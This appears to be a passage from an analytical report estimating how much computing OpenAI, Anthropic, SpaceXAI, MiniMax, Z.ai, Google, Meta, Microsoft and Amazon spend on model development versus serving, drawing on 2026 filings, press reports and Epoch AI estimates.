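OpenAI rents nearly all of its computing, so the cost appears in its quarterly expenses. *OpenAI's light balance sheet faces a hard IPO look* (Dina, 2026) reports that the company had no debt at the end of March and capital spending of only $46 million for the quarter. Its compute spending therefore cannot exceed its expenses.

In the first quarter of 2026, OpenAI's cost of revenue, mainly inference, was $3.5 billion, and its research and development expense was $8.6 billion, according to a report by The Information summarised in *烧钱与营收同步三倍增长，OpenAI Q1财务数据凸显AI盈利困局* (龙, 2026). Research and development was 71% of the two combined, almost the same as in 2025. No such division of costs has been reported for any other quarter of 2026.

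Turning this into a compute split takes some guesswork. In 2025, payments to Microsoft made up 55% of research and development spending. The same proportion in the first quarter of 2026 would mean $4.7 billion of development compute, or 57% of all compute if serving cost $3.5 billion. OpenAI had another $2.9 billion of costs, presumably for marketing and administration. If half of that was compute for free users, development's share would be 49%. For a high estimate, if all of the quarter's $2.3 billion of stock pay went to researchers and the rest of the research expense was compute, development compute would have cost $6.3 billion, or 64% of the total. The quarter's figures are consistent with both an even split and the plan.

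Only totals are available for the later quarters. OpenAI's operating loss, excluding stock pay, grew from $10.1 billion in the second quarter (Dina, *OpenAI revenue hits $10bn a quarter as its adjusted losses widen*, 2026) to $10.9 billion in the third, as reported by the Wall Street Journal (金融界, *OpenAI季度营收暴增近50%至百亿美元，但亏损仍在扩大*, 2026). The Journal's second-quarter figure of $12.3 billion includes stock pay (CBINEWS, *OpenAI二季度营收增长18%，但亏损加剧*, 2026), so it is not comparable with the third-quarter figure.

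| OpenAI in 2026 ($ billion) | First quarter | Second quarter | Third quarter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Revenue | 5.7 | 6.7 | 10.0 |
| Operating loss, including stock pay | 9.3 | 12.3 | 13.5 |
| Stock pay | 2.3 | 2.2 | 2.6 |
| Costs other than stock pay | 12.7 | 16.8 | 20.9 |

The last row gives OpenAI's costs other than stock pay, calculated by adding revenue to the operating loss and subtracting stock pay. They come to $50.4 billion for the nine months. In 2025, the reported cloud bill was about 58% of these costs. At that ratio, OpenAI would have spent $29 billion on compute by the end of September 2026 and would need to spend almost $21 billion in the last quarter to reach Brockman's figure of $50 billion. That is as much as it spent on everything except stock pay in the third quarter. Either compute has become a much larger part of OpenAI's costs or the company will miss Brockman's figure.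 In November, Epoch AI's *Our latest work* (2026) still showed OpenAI's compute spending tripling each year, which would give about $49 billion for 2026, but that growth rate may depend on the $50 billion projection.

Serving will probably cost more than OpenAI planned. By the end of September, its revenue was running at about $50 billion a year. If it grows no further, 2026 revenue will be about $35 billion, rather than the forecast $30 billion. OpenAI's gross margin in the first quarter was 39%, well below the 52% to 67% it expected in the coming years. At 39%, cost of revenue for the year would be about $21 billion instead of $14.4 billion. If total compute spending were still $50 billion, at most about $29 billion, or 57%, would be left for development. Free users' compute booked under marketing would lower that further. OpenAI has cut prices since the first quarter, which reduces the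 margin, but cheaper ways of running its models could raise it.

OpenAI filed confidentially for a stock-market listing in June 2026. A public prospectus could settle some of these questions, as Anthropic's did for its own split.

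## Splits at Anthropic, xAI, MiniMax and Z.ai from their stock-market filings

Companies must publish detailed accounts before selling shares to the public. The Chinese developers MiniMax and Z.ai did so for their listings in January 2026. SpaceX, which owns SpaceXAI (formerly xAI), and Anthropic filed prospectuses later that year. In 2025, development took about 79% of compute spending at MiniMax and 95% at Z.ai, over slightly different periods. At Anthropic it took about 60% in 2025, and probably between half and three quarters in the first half of 2026. SpaceX's accounts combine SpaceXAI with other businesses, so they allow only a rough guess at SpaceXAI's split.

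### Anthropic in 2025

In December 2025, The Information reported that Anthropic expected revenue of $4.5 billion for the year, had a gross margin of 40% and had spent $4.1 billion on training its models. Epoch AI treats the $4.1 billion as development compute and infers from the margin that serving cost the other 60% of revenue, or $2.7 billion. Development would then be 60% of the combined $6.8 billion.

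The true share could be higher if the $4.1 billion excludes experiments that Anthropic doesn't count as training, or if the $2.7 billion includes customer support or payment fees. It could be lower if the 40% margin excludes the cost of serving free users.

Anthropic spent $7.33 billion on "compute and infrastructure" in 2025, according to Kanchwala's *Anthropic's IPO Filing Reveals $42 Billion Loss & $518 Billion Spending Plan*. Other figures from the prospectus are consistent with this total. Sacra's *Anthropic* gives $4.38 billion for the first nine months, which leaves $2.95 billion for the last quarter. Revenue in that quarter was $2.04 billion, or 69 cents for each dollar spent on compute. *Anthropic's S-1, by the numbers* (Tully, 2026) gives the same ratio, taken from the filing.

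The accounts therefore show $0.53 billion more compute spending than the press figures, a difference of 8%. The effect on the split depends on what the extra money paid for.

| Treatment of the extra $0.53 billion | Development ($ billion) | Serving ($ billion) | Development share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Left out, as in the press figures | 4.10 | 2.70 | 60% |
| All development | 4.63 | 2.70 | 63% |
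| All serving | 4.10 | 3.23 | 56% |

Some of it may have paid for storage and networks that fit neither category well. The gross margin affects the estimate more. Revenue was $4.585 billion, so an error of ten percentage points in the margin would move $0.46 billion between serving and development, changing development's share by about six points. Development's share of the $7.33 billion would be 56% at a 30% margin and 69% at a 50% margin. A reasonable range for 2025 is 55% to 70%.

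Epoch AI's estimate of Anthropic's total costs was less accurate. Epoch AI added a projected loss of $5.2 billion to revenue and got expenses of $9.7 billion, which would make development compute 42% of Anthropic's spending. But the projected loss excluded depreciation and probably stock pay. Kanchwala reports an operating loss of more than $8 billion, so expenses were at least $12.6 billion, and development compute was roughly a third of them. The compute figures differed by only $0.53 billion, so most of the missing expense must have been something other than compute. Dina (2026), in *'We must pay Google the difference'*, reports that Anthropic's net loss for the year was $42 billion, but that $34 billion of it was an accounting charge.

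### Anthropic in 2026

Anthropic's October prospectus contained accounts up to the end of June. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Filing Shows $8.945 Billion in Compute and Infrastructure Expense* (2026) reports that in the first half of 2026 the company had a compute and infrastructure expense of $8.945 billion and revenue of $16.286 billion. On 2 November Anthropic filed an amendment with unaudited third-quarter results.

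| Period | Revenue ($ billion) | Compute and infrastructure ($ billion) | Revenue per dollar of compute |
|---|---|---|---|
| First nine months of 2025 | 2.5 | 4.4 | $0.58 |
| Fourth quarter of 2025 | 2.0 | 2.9 | $0.69 |
| First quarter of 2026 | 4.7 | 3.4 | $1.40 |
| Second quarter of 2026 | 11.6 | 5.6 | $2.08 |
| Third quarter of 2026 | 17.0 | 9.9 | $1.72 |

This single compute expense includes the cost of training new models, as Lorica notes in *Anthropic's IPO* (2026). It presumably also includes staff use of Claude, since Anthropic lists internal use among its reasons for needing more computing, along with research, model development and customer demand.

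The separate R&D figures that Downing found must come from elsewhere in the prospectus. They put development above 50%, and the revenue figures help show how far above.

In the third quarter, Anthropic's compute spending rose 78% from the previous quarter while its revenue rose 47%, and it went from an operating profit of $974 million to an operating loss of $567 million. According to *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute* (Rijo, 2026), the company blames the loss mainly on $5.0 billion of compute under short-term commitments and $2.0 billion of non-cash charges for matching employees' donations. Because short-term compute is more expensive, the number of chips Anthropic could use probably grew by less than 78%.

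### What revenue per dollar of compute can reveal

Anthropic presents revenue divided by compute expense as a measure of its efficiency. The ratio says nothing about the split without a gross margin. If serving compute is the only cost that counts towards the margin, the connection is:

serving share of compute = (1 − gross margin) × revenue ÷ compute

At a 70% margin, for example, serving would have cost 30% of the second quarter's $11.6 billion revenue, or $3.5 billion. That would be 62% of the $5.6 billion compute expense, leaving 38% for development. The table gives the serving share for four possible margins.

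| Period | Revenue ÷ compute | 40% margin | 55% margin | 70% margin | 85% margin |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2025 | 0.63 | 38% | 28% | 19% | 9% |
| First quarter of 2026 | 1.40 | 84% | 63% | 42% | 21% |
| Second quarter of 2026 | 2.08 | Impossible | 94% | 62% | 31% |
| Third quarter of 2026 | 1.72 | Impossible | 77% | 52% | 26% |

The impossible entries would have serving cost more than all of Anthropic's compute, so the margin must have been at least 52% in the second quarter and 42% in the third.

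The ratio gives no such limit for 2025 because Anthropic's revenue was smaller than its compute bill. Even with a margin of zero, 37% of compute would have been left for development.

With a 40% margin, Anthropic's development compute cost about $1.7 billion in the last quarter of 2025. The company was expanding quickly, so it probably spent at least as much on development in the second quarter of 2026. If so, serving cost at most $3.8 billion in that quarter, which raises the minimum margin to 67% and means development took at least 31% of compute spending.

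Downing's finding that most compute goes to R&D is a stronger claim still. For development to exceed half of compute spending in the first half of 2026, serving must have cost less than $4.5 billion, which requires a margin above 72%. Palazzolo discusses a margin of 85% in *Why Anthropic's 85% Margin Is a Reality Check for Skeptics*. If that is the margin after deducting all serving compute, serving took 27% of compute spending in the first half and development took 73%. Development's share would be lower if the 85% leaves out free users or covers only some of Anthropic's products.

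A margin above 72% would be a big improvement on the 40% reported for 2025. The margin certainly improved, since revenue grew 5.7-fold between the last quarter of 2025 and the second quarter of 2026 while total compute spending less than doubled.

The fall in the ratio from 2.08 to 1.72 in the third quarter is weak evidence that Anthropic moved compute towards development, because higher prices could also explain it. If short-term compute costs 50% more than long-term compute, the $5.0 billion of short-term compute would have cost $3.3 billion under long contracts, and the total bill would have been $8.2 billion. Revenue per dollar of compute would then have been $2.07, almost the same as in the second quarter. The real premium isn't public, however, and Anthropic may have bought some short-term compute in the second quarter too.

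Price cuts also lowered the ratio. Lower prices on new model versions, together with contractual discounts, reduced revenue by about $600 million between the two quarters, according to *Anthropic’s growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* (Nolan, 2026). Adding that amount back would raise the ratio only to 1.78, so the cuts explain much less of the fall than a 50% premium would.

Comparing the ratio with OpenAI's requires an adjustment for sales through cloud partners. OpenAI's estimate implies that Anthropic's revenue would be 27% lower under OpenAI's accounting rules. That would lower the second-quarter ratio from 2.08 to about 1.5, with no change in how Anthropic used its chips. The estimate comes from a competitor, so the true adjustment may be smaller.

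### Anthropic's commitments to buy more compute

Press totals for Anthropic's future compute commitments range from $518 billion to $895 billion. The October filing left the overall total blank, as Rijo points out, so reporters added up different parts of it. Dina's total comes from a draft that Reuters saw in September, while Forlini, Tully and Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, wrote about the October filing. The November amendment supplied the total, and EconoTimes' *Anthropic Discloses $895.4 Billion in Commitments, $16.96 Billion Q3 Revenue* (2026) explains what that total covers.

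| Total ($ billion) | Source | What it includes |
|---|---|---|
| 518 | Dina | Commitments in the September draft, most of which Anthropic can't cancel |
| 542–567 | Forlini | 417 for capacity starting in 2026 and 2027, plus 125–150 for capacity starting between 2028 and 2031 |
| 630 | Tully | Seven infrastructure service agreements and equipment leases |
| About 800 | Mowshowitz | A rounded overall figure |
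| 895.4 | EconoTimes | All purchase commitments and leases, including leases that haven't started and deals signed after 30 September |

Some of the gap between Forlini's total and the November figure is real growth. Anthropic kept signing contracts during the autumn, and its commitment to Google's cloud alone rose from $114.5 billion in the October filing to $121.3 billion a week later. But most of the gap is too large to be explained by growth, and probably comes from leases and recent deals that the $417 billion excludes. Forlini describes the $417 billion as a deal signed on 31 December 2025, but it is more likely a running total, since it covers various providers and contracts lasting from one to 20 years.

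Capacity that Anthropic has arranged without agreeing a fixed price also causes confusion. Anthropic estimates that it could cost $150 billion to $175 billion on top of the November figure of $895.4 billion. Forlini's $125 billion to $150 billion looks like an earlier version of this estimate, in which case that total includes payments that the November figure excludes. Adding the newer estimate to the November figure gives $1.05 trillion to $1.07 trillion.

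Anthropic may not have to pay all of this. According to Tully, it can't cancel 70% of the $630 billion, which is the $441 billion in some headlines. In the November figures, $213.8 billion is in contracts that Anthropic can end or that take effect only under certain conditions, which leaves about $682 billion of firmer commitments. Some of the long contracts are take-or-pay, so Anthropic must pay for the capacity even if it doesn't use it.

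About half of the payments, $447.5 billion, are due before 2031, and nearly all of the rest are due between 2031 and 2045. Anthropic owes $69.8 billion in the 12 months after September 2026, compared with $39.5 billion a year at its third-quarter rate of spending. Its compute bill therefore seems likely to rise by about three quarters, although payments due in a year can differ from that year's expense, and Anthropic can buy more.

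None of these totals shows how compute will be divided among training, inference and research in the future. Anthropic has contracts for up to five gigawatts of capacity from Amazon and another five gigawatts of Google's chips through Google and Broadcom, according to Futurum Group. Capacity from one supplier isn't tied to one use, because Anthropic has software that places its work on different suppliers' chips.

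Anthropic's computing contracts make the share left for development depend more on sales. Sacra estimates that Anthropic's revenue was running at $80 billion a year at the end of October. If revenue stayed there and serving cost a quarter of it, serving would use $20 billion of the $69.8 billion Anthropic owes for computing over the year after September, leaving 71% for development or idle chips. If revenue doubled at the same margin, serving would use $40 billion and leave 43%. Kahn (2026) notes in *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute* that customers can leave at any time, so Anthropic can't be sure which case is closer. By the end of September, customers had signed contracts for $13.8 billion of future revenue, a fifth of what Anthropic owes for that year's computing.

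### SpaceXAI and the Colossus rental

SpaceX's AI segment, which includes the social network X, spent $14 billion more cash than it brought in during 2025, according to Morningstar's *A deleted disclosure in SpaceX’s IPO filing*. That figure is a poor measure of the year's compute spending because it includes the full price of chips and buildings that SpaceX will use for years.

Research accounted for 78% of the $1.85 billion rise in SpaceX's infrastructure and cloud costs in 2025. Depreciation on GPUs rose by another $1.67 billion, and the split depends heavily on where the accounts record it.

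| Where the extra GPU depreciation belongs | Development's share of the total increase |
|---|---|
| All in research | 88% |
| Divided like the infrastructure and cloud costs | 78% |
| All in cost of revenue | 41% |

The last case is unlikely, since xAI was training large models on its own GPUs throughout the year. Running X also inflates the cost of revenue. Most of the growth in xAI's compute in 2025 therefore probably went to development. This is weaker evidence of how xAI split its total compute spending, because spending in 2024 may have been divided differently.

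Anthropic pays SpaceX $1.25 billion a month for Colossus capacity. At the typical price of $2 an hour for each H100-equivalent, that would cover about 860,000 of them for the whole month, or 430,000 at $4 an hour. The first Colossus site had only about 167,000 at the end of 2024, so Anthropic either has a large part of the second site as well or pays far more than $2 an hour.

The rental may not have taken many chips away from SpaceXAI's own work. Morningstar describes the rented capacity as dormant, which would mean that SpaceXAI gave up room for growth and kept its current jobs running elsewhere. If the chips were in use, SpaceXAI had to move or stop those jobs. In both cases, any estimate of SpaceXAI's compute that starts from the chips SpaceX owns must subtract the first Colossus site. Once Google is using the 110,000 GPUs it has agreed to rent, the estimate must subtract those too.

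The rental could also distort a split based on SpaceX's accounts. SpaceX still records depreciation on the rented chips, and may reasonably include it in cost of revenue because the chips now earn rent. An analyst who treated cost of revenue as serving would mistake the rental for a shift by SpaceXAI towards serving its own models. Suppose SpaceX had 100 chips and rented 40 to Anthropic, while SpaceXAI used 48 for development and 12 for serving. SpaceXAI's development share would be 80%, but counting the rented chips as serving would reduce it to 48%, even though Anthropic might be using all 40 for development.

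Anthropic's later agreements with SpaceX could make the rental business much larger. The first contract runs until May 2029 and is worth about $45 billion. Forlini reports that deals signed between May and October 2026 give Anthropic access to up to $120.5 billion of SpaceX's computing through 2029, so the later ones could add around $75 billion. SpaceX may build new data centres to supply some of this. Otherwise, SpaceXAI will have to give up more of the fleet. Either side can withdraw from the first contract on 90 days' notice, so SpaceX could take those chips back if SpaceXAI needed them.

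Anthropic probably counts at least some of its SpaceX rent as short-term compute because the same clause lets it leave the contract. Three months of that rent come to $3.75 billion, or 38% of Anthropic's compute expense in the third quarter. If none of it were part of the $5.0 billion of short-term compute, only $1.1 billion would be left for all the long-term capacity from Amazon, Google and Microsoft. That is hard to believe, since Anthropic's whole compute bill was already $3.4 billion in the first quarter, before it rented anything from SpaceX.

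Morningstar's estimate of how profitable the rental is should be treated with caution. It concludes that the rent would repay SpaceX's spending on AI infrastructure in under a month, using a cost of $2.7 million per megawatt for the first two clusters at the second Colossus site. That cost comes from a draft of SpaceX's prospectus and almost certainly excludes the chips. The first Colossus site cost about $36,000 per H100-equivalent in 2024. At about 1,450 watts per H100, a megawatt can run 690 of them, so the cost is roughly $25 million per megawatt, nine times Morningstar's figure. At that cost, a month's rent would pay for 50 megawatts, before electricity and staff. Morningstar also compares costs at the second site with rent that is in large part for the first.

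### MiniMax and Z.ai

The two Chinese companies, MiniMax and Z.ai, disclosed enough for Epoch AI to calculate development and serving compute separately. MiniMax's figures cover the first nine months of 2025, and Z.ai's cover the first six. Anthropic's figures are the press estimates for the full year.

| $ million | Anthropic, 2025 | MiniMax, January–September 2025 | Z.ai, January–June 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
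| Revenue | 4,500 | 53 | 27 |
| Development compute | 4,100 | 142 | 183 |
| Serving compute | 2,700 | 38 | 9 |
| Development share of compute | 60% | 79% | 95% |
| Serving compute as a share of revenue | 60% | 72% | 33% |
| Revenue per dollar of compute | $0.66 | $0.29 | $0.14 |

Only the shares of spending are directly comparable, because the filings cover periods of different lengths. Per month, Z.ai spent about $31 million on development compute, MiniMax $16 million, and Anthropic around $340 million. At both Chinese companies, final training runs accounted for only a minority of that spending.

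The three companies spent similar shares of their operating expenses on compute: 57% at MiniMax, 62% at Z.ai, and at most 58% at Anthropic, according to its accounts. The large differences in development share therefore come from how the companies used their compute, and mainly from how much they had sold.

A developer needs a lot of compute to build a competitive model, even if few people pay for it. Anthropic earned $1.10 for each dollar it spent on development compute, while MiniMax earned 37 cents and Z.ai 15 cents. Low revenue is enough to explain why development took such a high share of MiniMax's compute spending. If MiniMax had earned as much per development dollar as Anthropic, and serving had still cost 72% of revenue, that share would have been 56%, slightly below Anthropic's.

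The same adjustment would lower Z.ai's development share only to 73%, because Z.ai spent so little on serving compared with its revenue. One possible reason is that Z.ai publishes its models' parameters, so other companies can run the models on their own chips. MiniMax does this too, so it can't be the whole explanation. Z.ai's serving compute cost only $9 million, so a small change in what it counted as serving would noticeably change the ratio of serving cost to revenue. Moving $9 million from development to serving would double the serving cost but lower the development share only from 95% to 91%.

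Anthropic's split may have resembled MiniMax's in early 2025, when it brought in about 40 cents of revenue for each dollar it spent on compute, according to Lorica. If its margin was already 40%, serving took 24% of compute spending and development took 76%, close to MiniMax's 79%. If its margin was zero, development took 60%, and Anthropic's split hardly changed during the year even as its revenue multiplied.

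## How Google, Meta, Microsoft and Amazon divide chips between frontier models and other products

Anthropic, MiniMax and Z.ai sell little besides AI models, so almost all of their compute goes to development or serving. Google and Meta also need chips for advertising and recommendation systems, and Google, Microsoft and Amazon need them for cloud customers. Google, Meta, Microsoft, Amazon and Oracle together owned 71% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024, according to Epoch AI.

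To estimate a split at one of these companies, an analyst first has to work out how many of its chips are used for frontier models, then divide those chips between development and serving. Frontier models probably get around half of the chips at Google and Meta, with a wide margin of error. Outsiders know much less about Microsoft and Amazon.

### Google

Google's DeepMind division develops the Gemini models. Epoch AI defines DeepMind's compute as everything the division uses for research and training, plus the chips that run its models for businesses and consumers. That includes AI Overviews in Google's search results but excludes advertising systems. The boundary is not exact, because some of DeepMind's research may also support those systems.

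In 2025, about half of Google's machine-learning compute served Google Cloud, which sells computing and AI services to other companies. Anat Ashkenazi, chief financial officer of Google's parent company, Alphabet, said in the *2025 Q4 Earnings Call* (2026) that she expected Cloud to get "just over half" in 2026. It isn't clear whether she was measuring power, dollars or operations.

Google Cloud sells Gemini to businesses, so part of its half counts as DeepMind's compute. Epoch AI combines the two halves like this:

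DeepMind's share = Cloud's share × DeepMind's part of Cloud + (1 − Cloud's share) × DeepMind's part of the rest

Its central guesses are that DeepMind-related work takes 35% of the Cloud half and 57% of the other half. These average to 46% overall, with a 90% interval of 32% to 67%. Google had about 3.42 million H100-equivalents running at the end of 2025, so DeepMind's share was about 1.58 million, with an interval of 1.01 million to 2.55 million.

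The table changes one input at a time, using Epoch AI's range for each and keeping the other two at their central values.

| Input | Epoch AI's range | Resulting DeepMind share |
|---|---|---|
| Cloud's share of Google's compute | 45–55% | 45–47% |
| DeepMind's part of the Cloud half | 20–61% | 39–59% |
| DeepMind's part of the other half | 40–81% | 38–58% |

The disclosed figure hardly affects the result, and the two guesses matter about equally. Epoch AI also assumes that the two guesses tend to be wrong in the same direction, which widens the simulation's interval. DeepMind's share would be 30% if both guesses were at the bottom of their ranges and 71% if both were at the top.

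Epoch AI estimates how the Cloud half is used by comparing Google with its competitors. It believes that Google sold less AI to businesses in 2025 than Anthropic or OpenAI did, and that Anthropic served all of its customers with fewer than a million H100-equivalents. Google therefore probably needed fewer than a million to serve its business customers too, or less than 58% of the roughly 1.7 million in the Cloud half. Outside customers rented much of the rest. Anthropic alone could have been using up to about 650,000, if Google supplied every chip in Anthropic's fleet except Amazon's Trainium chips.

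### Evidence on Google's other half

Epoch AI considers DeepMind's share of the non-Cloud half perhaps the most uncertain number in the model. One piece of evidence is "Alphabet-level activities", an expense line in Alphabet's accounts that rose from $9.2 billion in 2023 to $10.5 billion in 2024 and $16.8 billion in 2025. Alphabet says it consists mainly of shared AI research and development, though it also includes philanthropy, legal costs and some fines. Epoch AI thinks the AI part had reached an annual rate of $15 billion to $20 billion by the end of 2025, close to OpenAI's research and development expense of $19.2 billion for that year.

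If we also assume that half of that $17.5 billion a year went to compute and that each H100-equivalent cost Google $1 an hour, or $8,760 a year, Google could have paid for about a million H100-equivalents. That is slightly more than the roughly 900,000 that Epoch AI thinks OpenAI used for development.

A figure of one million H100-equivalents for research alone is hard to reconcile with Epoch AI's central guess, which gives DeepMind 57% of the non-Cloud half of Google's compute, or about 975,000 H100-equivalents, for both research and consumer products. Epoch AI says the million may be too high. If it were right and consumer products used another 200,000, DeepMind would have 70% of the non-Cloud half and 53% of Google's compute overall.

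The expense line doesn't give a reliable estimate, though, because reasonable assumptions lead to very different results. If AI research cost $15 billion a year and 30% of that was compute, DeepMind had about 500,000 H100-equivalents for research. If it cost $20 billion, 60% was compute and each H100-equivalent cost 80 cents an hour, DeepMind had 1.7 million, the entire non-Cloud half. The line may also omit research that Google charges to a particular product.

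SemiAnalysis, a chip-industry research firm, estimated that about 40% of all Google's compute went to DeepMind training, presumably including research. That would be 80% of the non-Cloud half, leaving only 20% of that half for consumer Gemini, advertising, search, maps and self-driving cars. Epoch AI thinks this estimate conflicts with Alphabet's statement about Cloud. Google's advertising revenue is similar to Meta's, and Meta uses a large part of its AI compute to recommend posts and advertisements, so 20% seems too little. DeepMind's true share could still be somewhat above 46%, but the evidence supports only a rough estimate of "about half".

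These figures also set an upper limit on the share of DeepMind's compute that went to development. By Epoch AI's central guesses, serving Gemini through Cloud took 17.5% of Google's compute, while development and consumer serving together took 28.5%. Development was therefore at most 62% of DeepMind's compute, and the actual share was lower because the 28.5% includes consumer serving. The limit would be 74% with the lowest guess for DeepMind's part of Cloud, and 48% with the highest.

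Epoch AI estimates that DeepMind's share of Google's fleet was 44% in 2024, with an interval of 25% to 76%, and calls this "a fairly unprincipled guess". DeepMind's estimated compute nearly quadrupled in 2025, from 420,000 H100-equivalents to 1.58 million, almost entirely because Google's fleet expanded.

### What Google's executives said in 2026

Ashkenazi repeated the figure of half or just over half at an investor conference in March, according to a transcript published by Alphabet (2026). Stratechery's *An Interview with Google Cloud CEO Thomas Kurian About the Agentic Moment* reports that Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, said in April that half of Google's capital spending was going to Cloud. The two figures measure different things, because capital spending includes buildings, networks and chips that aren't running yet. A small rise in Cloud's share would matter little for DeepMind.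 If Cloud's share rose from 50% to 52% and nothing else changed, DeepMind's share would fall by less than half a percentage point.

In July, Pichai said that Google first allocates the chips it needs for frontier development (Haranas, 2026, *Google CEO On Gemini 4, Allocating TPUs, AI Models And Gemini Enterprise*). Within Cloud, Google uses its chips mainly to serve its own models. When customers want to rent TPUs, the chips Google designs, Google increasingly looks for space in the customers' own data centres or those of other companies.

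In October Pichai said that giving DeepMind first claim on compute meant "forgoing short-term revenues" at Cloud (EconoTimes, *Google Gives Google DeepMind Compute Priority as 2027 Cloud Capacity Tightens*, 2026). He called the compute for frontier work non-negotiable (龙, *谷歌CEO最新访谈*). But he gave no figure for DeepMind's allocation, and first claim doesn't necessarily mean the largest share. If Google had 100 chips and DeepMind's research needed 25, Google could allocate those 25 first and still give Cloud 50.

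Google Cloud also has a strong claim on the chips. Its revenue doubled in a year to $31 billion in the third quarter of 2026 (Gerut, 2026). Its backlog of signed orders grew from $240 billion at the end of 2025 to $514 billion by mid-2026. In April, Pichai said Cloud's revenue "would have been higher" if Google had been able to meet demand, MarketBeat reports.

The price Google is paying for extra capacity shows how short of chips it is. It is renting 110,000 GPUs from SpaceX for $920 million a month from October 2026. Epoch AI counts these as about 280,000 H100-equivalents, which makes the price about $4.50 an hour for each, more than four times what Epoch AI thinks Google's own chips cost it.

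### Meta

Meta Superintelligence Labs, called Meta AI before 2025, develops Meta's frontier models. The main competing use of Meta's chips is recommending posts, videos and advertisements to Facebook and Instagram users. The recommendation systems now use transformers, the type of neural network behind language models, and Meta trains them on thousands of GPUs.

Meta's advertising business earns over $200 billion a year, and the company credits AI recommendations with much of the increase in time people spend on its apps. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) suggests that recent improvements to these recommendation systems could be worth tens of billions of dollars a year. The Superintelligence Labs therefore have to compete for chips with systems that are already very profitable.

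Epoch AI estimates the division's compute much as it estimates DeepMind's. The figures are medians from simulations, so they don't multiply or add up exactly.

| End of 2025 | Google | Meta |
|---|---|---|
| Chips owned (million H100-equivalents) | 4.98 | 2.31 |
| Share of those chips running | 69% | 74% |
| Chips running (million) | 3.42 | 1.72 |
| Frontier division's share | 46% (32–67%) | 52% (33–81%) |
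| Frontier division's part of the parent's chips (million) | 1.58 | 0.89 |
| Rented from other companies (million) | Not included | 0.09 |
| Frontier division's total (million) | 1.58 (1.01–2.55) | 1.00 (0.61–1.64) |

Meta's total leaves out MTIA, the chip it designs itself, because Meta had relatively few of them in 2025.

The 52% rests on less evidence than Google's 46%. In early 2025 Meta said that most of that year's capital spending would go to its "core business". That category includes spending unrelated to AI, so the statement doesn't show that recommendation systems would get most of the new AI chips. For example, if 70% of capital spending was for AI and the core business took 51% of the total, including the 30% that wasn't for AI, recommendation systems would get 21% of the total. That is 30% of the AI spending, so the other 70% could have gone to generative AI. Meta also made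 the statement before it began hiring heavily for the Superintelligence Labs.

Later in the year Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, promised the division "industry-leading levels of compute" and the most compute per researcher. The promise shows how the company's priorities had changed, but he gave no figure. A small team could have the most compute per researcher and still use a minority of Meta's chips. Zuckerberg may also have meant only the chips that researchers use for experiments, not those for large training runs or serving.

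On a podcast in mid-2025, some outside analysts estimated that recommendation systems used 50% to 60% of Meta's GPUs, which would leave 40% to 50% for frontier AI. SemiAnalysis estimates that about half of the compute Meta added in 2025 went to its Superintelligence Labs.

Frontier AI's share of Meta's whole fleet can differ from its share of the chips added in a year. Epoch AI estimates that Meta's running fleet grew from 562,000 to 1.72 million H100-equivalents during 2025 and that frontier AI had 45% of it at the start. If half of the added chips went to frontier AI, its share of the fleet at the end of the year was 48%. However, SemiAnalysis attributes only a small part of Meta's 2024 compute to the division. If frontier AI started 2025 with 10% of the fleet instead of 45%, its share at the end of the year would be 37%.

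The 10% figure is probably too low. By late 2024 Meta had built a cluster of 100,000 H100s for training frontier models, about 18% of Epoch AI's central estimate for Meta's running fleet. Meta might not have used the whole cluster for one training run, but probably didn't share it with the recommendation teams. A share near half seems reasonable for the end of 2025, although the evidence doesn't rule out a third or two thirds.

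Meta could raise frontier AI's share of its compute by renting chips, without taking any away from recommendations. Its reported deals with CoreWeave, Google, Oracle and Nebius, a smaller cloud company, come to $7 billion to $8 billion a year. Epoch AI thinks that little of this capacity was available at the end of 2025, and for simplicity assigns all of the capacity to the Superintelligence Labs. At Epoch AI's price of $1.34 an hour per H100-equivalent, $7 billion a year would pay for about 600,000 H100-equivalents. Adding those to Meta's fleet at the end of 2025 would give frontier AI 64% of the total. Some of the rented chips belong to Google and would count towards Cloud's half of Google's chips.

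### Microsoft and Amazon

Microsoft and Amazon also develop large models, but Epoch AI describes these efforts as less mature than Google's or Meta's. It says it knows little about their size, but that they could be using a lot of compute by now because both companies are so large.

The chips in Google, Meta, Microsoft and Amazon's data centres have four main uses: renting to developers such as OpenAI and Anthropic, renting to other customers, running other developers' models in the companies' own products, and developing and running the companies' own models. Public evidence is scarce for all but the first.

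The clearest evidence, though partial, is for Amazon's Trainium chips. Amazon disclosed that it had deployed 1.4 million Trainium2 chips by early 2026, which Epoch AI estimates would draw about 1.2 gigawatts. Anthropic reportedly had 1.4 gigawatts of capacity at the end of 2025. If Trainium2 chips made up half of that capacity, Anthropic was using about 58% of Amazon's Trainium2 supply.

Data centre estimates support a similar figure. Epoch AI estimates that the Indiana campus Amazon built for Anthropic held about 700,000 Trainium2 chips, or half of the total. A second large site in Mississippi probably serves Anthropic too, and including it would raise the share to around 73%. This leaves roughly 400,000 to 700,000 Trainium2 chips for Amazon's other customers and its own models. Amazon also has many Nvidia chips, which it may divide quite differently.

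Apart from renting out chips, Microsoft's best-documented use of them is running OpenAI's models, which took about 440,000 H100-equivalents at the end of 2025 by Epoch AI's high estimate. Microsoft also rents chips from other companies, so counting only the chips it owns would understate what it has available. It was almost certainly the customer that provided 72% of CoreWeave's revenue in 2025.

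A rough calculation gives a minimum for the compute these companies use for everything besides supplying OpenAI and Anthropic. Manufacturers had sold about 20 million H100-equivalents worldwide by the end of 2025, so the five companies' 71% share was about 14.2 million. Subtracting what Google and Meta owned leaves 6.9 million for Amazon, Microsoft and Oracle. If 60% to 80% of that capacity was running, it amounted to 4.1 million to 5.5 million H100-equivalents.

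OpenAI and Anthropic together used about 2.9 million. Even if they had rented all of them from Amazon, Microsoft and Oracle, 1.2 million to 2.6 million would have remained for other customers, Microsoft's use of OpenAI's models, and the three cloud companies' own models. The actual number was higher, because OpenAI also rented from CoreWeave and Anthropic also rented from Google.

Long contracts probably limit how many of these chips Microsoft and Amazon could move to their own models. The investor Ben Horowitz has reportedly said that Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, described cloud computing as sold out until 2028. The remark is second-hand and doesn't show how much capacity Amazon had set aside for itself before selling the rest.

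### Frontier developers' share of the world's compute

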